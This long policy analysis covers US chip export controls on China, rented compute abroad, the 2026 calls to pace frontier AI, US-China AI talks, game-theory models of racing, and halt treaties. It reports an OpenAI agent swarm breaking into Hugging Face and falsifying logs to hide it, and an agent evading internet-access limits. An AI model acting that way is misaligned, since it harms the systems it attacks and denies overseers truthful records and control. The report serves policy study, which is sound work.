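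ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the rented share was a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and in April it had estimated the overall share at more than a third. Much of the rented capacity is in Johor, Malaysia. Between January and October, sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants were probably Chinese added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. The controls had therefore pushed some Chinese training into Malaysia without stopping it.

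On 16 November 2026, days after Huang resigned, the Bureau issued a rule against such rentals. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre in almost any country outside the United States now needs a licence if the centre will give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives the limit as a combined score of 12 million, on the same scale that the earlier controls used for single chips. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a leading Blackwell chip about 36,000, so roughly 760 H100s or 330 Blackwells reach the limit.

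Existing operators have ninety days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. A halt would also need this sort of pressure on small host states.

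The rule has large gaps. It exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which videos to show someone. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is probably the biggest customer of the company that runs the two largest Johor sites, and it could carry on much as before if the exemption is read generously. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. Industry insiders told the *Wall Street Journal* that Chinese firms were already exploring access to American and European data centres through local companies with no obvious ties to China.

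In ChinaTalk's model, the United States gains a little over a month of extra lead in compute by the end of 2028 for every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops. Stopping half would extend the lead by between five and six months. The gain depends heavily on enforcement, but the licensing office has little spare capacity and expects about a hundred more applications a year, each of which it must judge individually.

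By early December, Nvidia's best chips remained off limits to Chinese buyers, H200 sales were legal but had stopped, and large rentals needed a licence. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said no further restrictions were necessary, but Congress was considering several.

### Huawei's output

Huawei makes the most powerful Chinese AI chips. The *Wall Street Journal* reports that it planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest model in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. If each did half the work of an H100, that output would equal 375,000 H100s, less than a third of what Chinese companies were renting abroad. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States.

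Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking very large numbers of them, using what it learned from building telephone networks. According to people familiar with the matter, DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. If it succeeds, that would show that Chinese hardware can train a leading model, but not that China has enough hardware to train several and serve hundreds of millions of users.

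### China's countermeasures

China also controls supplies that other countries depend on. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which some specialised chips need. In December 2024, a day after Washington extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

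In October 2025 China went further and adopted an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which would have required companies anywhere in the world to get Beijing's permission to export certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce, and China suspended the new rules. The United States suspended its new rule extending restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries for a year from 10 November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). China had shown that it could get an American control suspended by threatening American factories' supply of rare earths.

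Beijing threatened countermeasures again after the rule on rented chips. It did not specify them, but Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* notes that the rare-earth truce expires on 10 January 2027. A coalition that used chips to enforce a halt would have to expect countermeasures from a state that refused to comply, and would need stockpiles or other suppliers before it began.

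China's refusal to let in most of the H200s is also a kind of countermeasure. It protects Huawei from competition and makes Chinese developers less dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off, but it leaves those developers short of compute in the meantime.

### How far behind is China?

How far Chinese models trail American ones seems like a natural measure of the controls' success. After nearly four years of controls, the estimated gaps are small. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

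Neither figure measures the effect of the controls alone. Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, regardless of country, and a developer may keep its best model closed. The British tests covered only two models and one kind of work. Chinese developers can also learn from American ones by reading published research and by training models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, which lets them catch up with much less compute than the leader needed. Some of their training used smuggled or rented American chips, so the gap partly reflects how far the controls failed to block access to those chips.

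Judging the controls' effect requires a comparison with how China would have done if it could have bought any chips it wanted, and that comparison is missing. Chinese developers have skilled engineers and plenty of electricity, so without the controls they might have drawn level or taken the lead. In that case, the controls could account for the whole of a four-month gap. But if Chinese firms would have trailed by four months anyway, the controls had no effect detectable by this measure.

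Even a large shortage of compute can cause only a short delay. Suppose the leaders' effective compute (their chips multiplied by the efficiency of their methods) grows tenfold each year. A developer with the same methods and a fraction *f* of the leaders' chips reaches any given level of effective compute log₁₀(1/*f*) years after them. With a third of the chips it is less than six months behind, and with a tenth it is a year behind. Distillation would shorten both delays. So the controls could have denied China most of the chips it wanted and still left a gap of only a few months.

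The amount of compute a country has matters more to an economy of AI-run companies than how soon its models reach a given level. If a country's models are five months behind its rival's and it has a tenth as many chips, it can run only about a tenth as many AI managers and engineers, and those will be slightly worse. The length of the lag indicates almost nothing about this shortfall, which shows up as queues and limits on use. DeepSeek restricted its chatbot in November 2026 to free computers for training, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, suspended new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the *Wall Street Journal* that compute shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

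The engineers' testimony is better evidence than either lag, because they had little reason to make American policy look effective and their accounts agree with what their companies did. The controls have probably denied Chinese developers a good deal of compute and delayed them by some months, but they haven't stopped those developers from producing models close to the best.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

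Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that the controls help China's chipmakers. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, as reported in Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. He had an interest in saying so, but economists without one make a similar argument. Haishi Li of Hong Kong University told NPR that the controls would slow Chinese AI developers but that Chinese chipmakers "have the whole Chinese market".

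A protected market could help Huawei. Sales fund its next design, and its engineers learn what to fix from customers' complaints. Customers also rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, which gives them less reason to return to Nvidia. Triolo says Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and Chinese firms haven't kept up with demand, but he thinks supply could improve from 2027, after four years of work on replacements for the tools the United States withheld. On this view, the controls would leave China short of chips for a few years, after which nobody could cut off its supply.

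Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing had chosen self-sufficiency anyway. Its industrial plans set targets for Chinese-made chips well before 2022. It also turned away most of the H200s Washington offered, which is hard to explain if a lack of American chips drove it to build its own. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, said the Chinese "intend to either steal the technology or build the technology, or both". If so, American sales would have given Chinese developers more compute in the meantime without slowing Huawei much. The controls may still have strengthened Beijing's resolve, since being cut off once gave it good reason to distrust later offers.

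Much of the disagreement about export controls comes from treating the controls on chips and the controls on chipmaking machines as one policy. Refusing to sell chips to China gives Huawei more customers, but refusing to sell the machines limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. So far, the limit on production has had the stronger effect. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so extra customers help it little until it has better factories. The *Wall Street Journal* puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. If Chinese factories caught up, the case for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would be stronger, but by then little of the US lead would be left to protect.

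### A control on one side only

When Nvidia can't sell a chip to China, another customer buys it, because demand for AI chips exceeds what TSMC and the memory makers can supply. For example, if factories could make 10 million AI chips a year and controls diverted 2 million of them from Chinese to American companies, world production would still be 10 million. In the formula *s*(1 − *L*), leakage would be close to 1, so the controls would remove almost nothing from the world total. Diverting chips this way was even an aim of the January 2026 rule, which forbade sales to China that would reduce the supply to American customers.

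Nvidia currently depends little on sales to China. In the quarter to 25 October, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110% on the year before, and licensed sales to China made up about 2% of that. The United States could therefore limit a rival's compute while its own companies expanded as fast as they could. To halt an economy of AI-run companies, it would have to apply the same controls to its own companies, which are Nvidia's biggest customers.

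The controls also do not switch off chips that a rival already has. If the 1.2 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rent are a third of their capacity for training the most advanced models, another 2.4 million are inside China, where the US cannot shut them down by denying a licence. Those chips will wear out and become obsolete over several years. Export controls could slow the growth of AI-run companies in a state that refuses to halt them, but shutting down the companies already running would require another measure, such as an agreement with that state.

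The chip sellers would also resist. China accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's $130 billion revenue in its 2025 financial year, and Huang lobbied for months to keep that business. A halt that ended sales of AI chips would threaten more than 90% of Nvidia's revenue. The US government would lose money too, because it had arranged to take a share of the sales to China that it allowed.

The H200 decision shows how such pressure can work, but how much it mattered is unclear. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Huang met Trump in late 2025, around the time a measure to give American buyers priority was dropped from the annual defence bill. The White House approved H200 sales weeks later. Huang has acknowledged giving $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed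 to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. None of this proves that Nvidia bought the decision, because Trump also wanted a deal with China and has often said that selling older chips is good for the United States. But Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that Trump telephoned Nvidia's directors in November 2026 to argue for Huang's return. The directors reinstated Huang less than two weeks after removing him.

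Some members of Congress want to take these decisions away from the president. One bill would let Congress block chip sales to countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales, and another would require trackers in advanced chips. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). A president could not trade away a statute as easily as a licensing policy. The sellers could still lobby Congress, which dropped the bill favouring American buyers only a year earlier.

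## The 2026 calls to slow AI and the US-China talks

Export controls slow a rival while the controlling state's own companies carry on. In 2026 many of the people who run and work at those companies asked for their own companies to slow down too. Their appeals, and the US-China talks that followed, come closer than anything earlier to testing whether rivalry between states prevents a slowdown. The test is imperfect because neither government offered to slow down and most of the appeals asked for much less than a halt.

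### The letter and Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The frontier means the most capable AI models. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling how fast AI research is automated. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI later if they had to, but did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

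In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which was making progress drastically faster. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by the broadcaster VOA. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

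He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

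Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when others proposed one, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

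None of this amounts to a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean stopping training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The second essay outlines legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development.

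Amodei combined pacing with measures to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines, better protection against theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation. These measures are consistent with pacing if the aim is to slow down without losing first place, since a leader with a longer lead can use more of it for safety work. Anthropic had argued elsewhere that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI. But a government that is offered coordination alongside such restrictions may reasonably see the offer as a request to stay behind.

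### Support and doubts in the industry

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

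Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that developers make AI safe by working in the open. Both had commercial reasons to doubt the need for a slowdown, since it would leave Nvidia with unsold chips and Meta was trying to catch up with its competitors.

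Amodei also had commercial reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that what Anthropic counts as best practice is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

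The executives' support is weak evidence that they would accept a real limit. Admitting evaluators is a small burden for a company, and endorsing a slowdown that depends on governments is no burden until the governments act. The employees' letter is slightly stronger evidence, because many signatories hold shares whose value depends on rapid progress.

### Pauses that companies made alone

Companies sometimes slowed down without waiting for their rivals. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. It announced on 18 August that it had suspended one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Less than a week later it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model. In late September, after an agent in training had got round OpenAI's limits on internet access, the company said it would pause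 other training and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. It then shelved the planned October release of an improved Astra, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

The US government imposed other delays. Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The US set these limits on its own companies, and none of them depended on what China did.

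There is little sign that competitors gained much. Anthropic lost weeks of sales of its best models in the middle of the year, yet in September Karpf described it as beating OpenAI and profitable for two quarters in a row. Anthropic and Google both announced new flagship models within about ten days of OpenAI's incident on 20 September, but most of the training must have happened before it. The pauses were also too short for us to learn much from them. A company that is several months ahead can pause for two weeks and still be ahead, and customers rarely change supplier over a delay they hardly notice.

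A year-long slowdown would be a harder test, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to predict the result. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. It compares them to a cyclist who saves a lot of energy by riding in the leader's slipstream. They benefit from distillation and from copying methods that American companies have already proved.

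If American companies worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months' worth of progress. Chinese companies working at full speed would make twelve months' worth and close almost all of the gap. But they would have less to copy as they got closer, and they would still be short of chips, so they would probably slow down before catching up. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it.

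It also considers a milder measure, in which American companies keep developing at the same rate but hold each new model back for six more months of testing. Chinese developers would then have older models to learn from, and might get no closer to the true American frontier. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this forecast rests on rough estimates. But if it is even roughly right, the United States could slow its own companies considerably without an agreement. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, takes the more common view that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work.

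### Why Washington refused

President Trump rejected the appeals. According to Alberto, he said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 26 September, the day after Xi Jinping ended a visit to Washington, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, he said he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, which he calls "super intelligence". He also called it "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that had to be watched, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

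Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By this argument, a slowdown would weaken American defences without removing the threat.

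People may oppose holding back on AI because they believe China would profit if the United States did so, or because they believe AI is overwhelmingly beneficial. The second belief would leave little reason to hold back even if China agreed to do the same. The frightened Americans Christiano describes hold only the first belief. Trump seems to hold both, so his refusal to hold back doesn't show that rivalry alone would have led him to refuse.

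American public opinion was not an obstacle to a slowdown. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited by josefely, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. By late November at least one member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, was calling for a pause in advanced AI development.

### Beijing's answer

China's official position was friendlier to cooperation than Trump's public remarks, but no more specific. In the Chinese account of the September talks, Xi told Trump that their countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. A United Nations forum would give China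 more influence than standards agreed among American companies and their allies.

The reaction to Amodei was much sharper. The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, described the proposed slowdown as an attempt to curb China's development and "uphold Washington’s monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Its editorials are not statements of government policy, but the suspicion reflects a real gap between the two countries. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%. A freeze at those levels would keep the American share five times as large as China's.

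The history of the chip controls adds to the suspicion. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general American concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned, around 2022, into a policy of slowing China. Chinese officials may see an American proposal that everyone slow down as another attempt to slow China.

Peter Salib, one of the law professors who proposed the A-corp, accepts the point and holds that any agreement must deal with it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual agreement. A threat might give China more reason to agree, but it would also confirm what the *Global Times* said about American motives, unless the agreement gave China something it couldn't get by waiting.

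Nobody in 2026 offered China a limit that would bind both countries on comparable terms. Amodei's proposal kept the chip controls, and Trump made no proposal. The events of 2026 therefore show that China was suspicious of an American company's plan, but not that it would have refused such a limit.

### The September dialogue and the November exchange

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China objected to American restrictions on its technology, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). That November, the two governments agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes new talks in September 2026, held while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails.

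The Washington summit produced a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. The main difference is that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI". Neither statement mentions a limit on development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

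Paul Triolo told VOA that for a channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

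Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips. In its account of the meeting, China called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the governments had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident channel, and that its scope and operation remained unclear.

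The main new result was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should take part in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not launch a major operation by itself. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but according to VOA it appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what these would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

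By the end of November, the talks had not required any company in either country to slow any of its work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He reasoned that the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to think it could catch up.

### When does refusing pay?

In July, Axios described the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, and people often describe the position of states the same way. As in a race to the bottom, each side does better by refusing to halt, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had both halted. The description may be wrong for states, because it assumes that a state that refuses to halt can enjoy what it wins.

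Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to halt their AI-run companies, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both halt, each gets 0. A state that lets its companies continue gains 4 from faster growth. If only one state continues, it gains another 4 in power over the other, which loses 4. By The Korea Times' figures, an American halt without leakage would raise China's share of the world's remaining AI compute from 15% to 60%, so the loss of power could be large.

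An uncontrolled AI economy would also do harm, and in Critch's story the harm reaches everyone. Let *h* be the harm each state can expect, on average, if an AI economy continues in either country. The table gives the results for two values of *h*.

| What the states do | *h* = 6 | *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 each | 0 each |
| Both continue | −2 each | −6 each |
| Only one continues | 2 for that state, −10 for the other | −2 for that state, −14 for the other |

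When *h* is 6, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by continuing whether China halts (2 rather than 0) or continues (−2 rather than −10). The same is true for China, so both continue and each gets −2, although each would get 0 if both halted.

When *h* is 10, the United States still prefers to continue if China does. But if China halts, the United States gets −2 from continuing and 0 from halting, so it prefers to halt. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. A halt can last without punishment for breaking it, provided each state trusts the other to keep it.

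With these numbers, both states prefer that both continue if *h* is below 4, so there is no dilemma. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if *h* is between 4 and 8, and in a stag hunt if it is above 8. Only the expected harm differs between these cases, while the growth and the power at stake stay the same. The governments can't observe the expected harm directly, so their choices depend on what they believe it to be.

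Expected harm (*h*) is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its harm. If a government rates that harm at 40, the stag hunt begins at a probability of 20%. If it rates the harm at 400, because it counts the lives of its whole population, the stag hunt begins at 2%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years. A government that believed him would be in a stag hunt unless it placed an unusually low value on survival. Trump has described the technology as almost completely good, which suggests that he puts *h* below 4. At that level, he would reject a halt even if China had already accepted it.

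Even in a stag hunt, a state may refuse to halt because it doesn't trust the other to do the same. In this example, halting is the better choice for the United States only if its confidence that China will halt too is above 8 divided by *h*, which is 80% when *h* is 10 and 40% when *h* is 20. Governments that think AI more dangerous therefore need less confidence in each other. If *h* is below 8, each state would want to break the agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it, and verification could help only by triggering penalties.

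### What racing does to safety

Competition can increase the harm, which the example treats as fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team, so its progress is its capability minus its care. The team with the most progress wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care.

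A team's choices also depend on its enmity, *e*, which measures how much it would mind losing to a rival that succeeds safely. At 0 it wouldn't mind at all, and at 1 it would regard the rival's success as no better than disaster. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower can let the leader win, or it can overtake by setting its level of care at least *d* below the leader's. The leader can raise its own level of care to *d*/*e* before the follower would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake.

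With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep its level of care at 0.6, and the probability of disaster is 40%. Full enmity lowers that level to 0.3 and raises the probability to 70%. Amodei's combination of pacing and export controls makes sense in this model, since a longer lead allows more care. But the controls may also increase enmity. If they lengthened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's level of care would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and the probability of disaster would rise from 40% to 50%.

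More competitors also make the race more dangerous, and so does more information about capabilities. Suppose two teams with full enmity have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each sets its level of care at 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50%. If each knows both capabilities, the probability averages 67%, because teams that discover they are nearly level cut almost all their care to get ahead. Regular estimates of how many months China is behind could therefore do some harm when the gap is small. This finding doesn't count against sharing news of accidents, because real governments, unlike the teams in the model, don't know exactly how dangerous their own carelessness is.

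In the model, a government also has some reason to refuse a halt. A state that continues alone has no close rival, so it can take more care. If that lowered the expected harm from 10 to 6 when only one state continued, the stag hunt in the table would become a prisoner's dilemma again, because the lone state would get 2 instead of −2. A confident leading state might well believe it could reduce the harm in this way.

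In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is self-defeating. A government would race because it expected superintelligence to give the winner a decisive military advantage. But if that were true, a rival about to lose would have good reason to attack before the other side was ready. A technology powerful enough to overwhelm another great power might also escape its makers' control, and a democracy that won would have given enormous power to very few people. They conclude that states face a problem of trust, as in the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

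In the example, if the risk of an attack cancelled out the extra 4 that a state gains by continuing alone, the stag hunt would begin when *h* reached 4 instead of 8, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. The argument is convincing for a sudden and decisive advantage, but less so for a gradual one. If AI-run companies made a country a little richer and better armed each year, its rival might never find a moment that justified a war, and the temptation to continue would remain. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) puts a related question to Amodei, who warns that AI could escape human control but also wants the United States to stay ahead in it. If AI becomes strong enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, why assume that the United States would still control it?

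### Evidence that could change a government's mind

Amodei predicts that a swarm of agents will be capable of taking over the internet at some point between March and September 2027. Smaller incidents before then would support his prediction, especially if they happened at several companies and grew worse as models improved. If more capable models instead became steadily better at staying within their instructions, governments would have good reason to lower their estimate of *h*. The embedded evaluators could help governments judge which is happening, because they see failures in training that the public doesn't.

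Both governments would need to believe the evidence. Chinese officials have little reason to accept warnings from American companies that want tighter controls on China and are about to sell shares. They would more readily believe tests that Chinese researchers had run on Chinese models. If the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected takes place, it could therefore be more useful than the incident channel, because each side could run the other's tests at home without revealing the results.

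Alarming evidence can also make a race more attractive. A swarm that could take over the internet would be a terrible accident, but a general might see it as a weapon. Suppose an incident persuaded the American government to raise *h* from 6 to 10 and its expected gain from continuing alone from 8 to 12. Its net payoff from continuing alone would still be 2, and it would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

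A general should also worry that the owner of such a swarm might not be able to direct it or even tell what it was doing. The Hugging Face attack provided some evidence of this. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI took another four days to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

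## Proposals for a halt enforced through chips

American export controls restrict China's supply of chips and leave American companies free to expand. Three proposals would use chips to restrain the countries that have the most of them, including the United States. Two are agreements between the United States and China, and the third relies on threats. All three are about superintelligence, so a government that wanted to stop an economy of AI-run companies would have to adapt them.

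### The MIRI draft treaty

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposal as a treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that acts only by consensus, and would then try to get every other state to join. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause alone would gain about six months, and that a joint pause not enforced in other countries might gain a couple of years.

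The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model:

1. Above 10²⁴ operations, it bans training.
2. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
3. Below 10²², they need no permission.

The ban starts a little below the amount of computation used to train the leading models of mid-2025. DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model.

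Governments would also have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility. A cluster small enough to remain undeclared could hardly train a banned model, because 16 H100s working at half their top speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and stay there to watch how the owner used them. To find undeclared chips, governments would rely on spies, sales records and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum. Governments could also ask for a challenge inspection, which the state being inspected must allow within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each one by consensus, so as drafted either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other with only its own intelligence.

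A state that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, this would make membership valuable, because only members could own chips. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

These threats might work on a middle-sized country. The draft includes no comparable measure in case China or the United States refuses, and the treaty needs both. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters, but the authors concede that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and endured the sanctions. They suggest stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, such as switches that let each great power permanently disable the other's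 chips.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more permissive agreement in *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A". In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate the most advanced AI together, so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners.

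Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A would steer AI development rather than stop it. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI grows quickly in the early 2030s, then pauses mid-decade, when models match human geniuses, to give researchers time to work on alignment. The two countries then deploy millions of these models. Plan A could therefore end in an economy of AI-run companies, though governments would have prepared for it.

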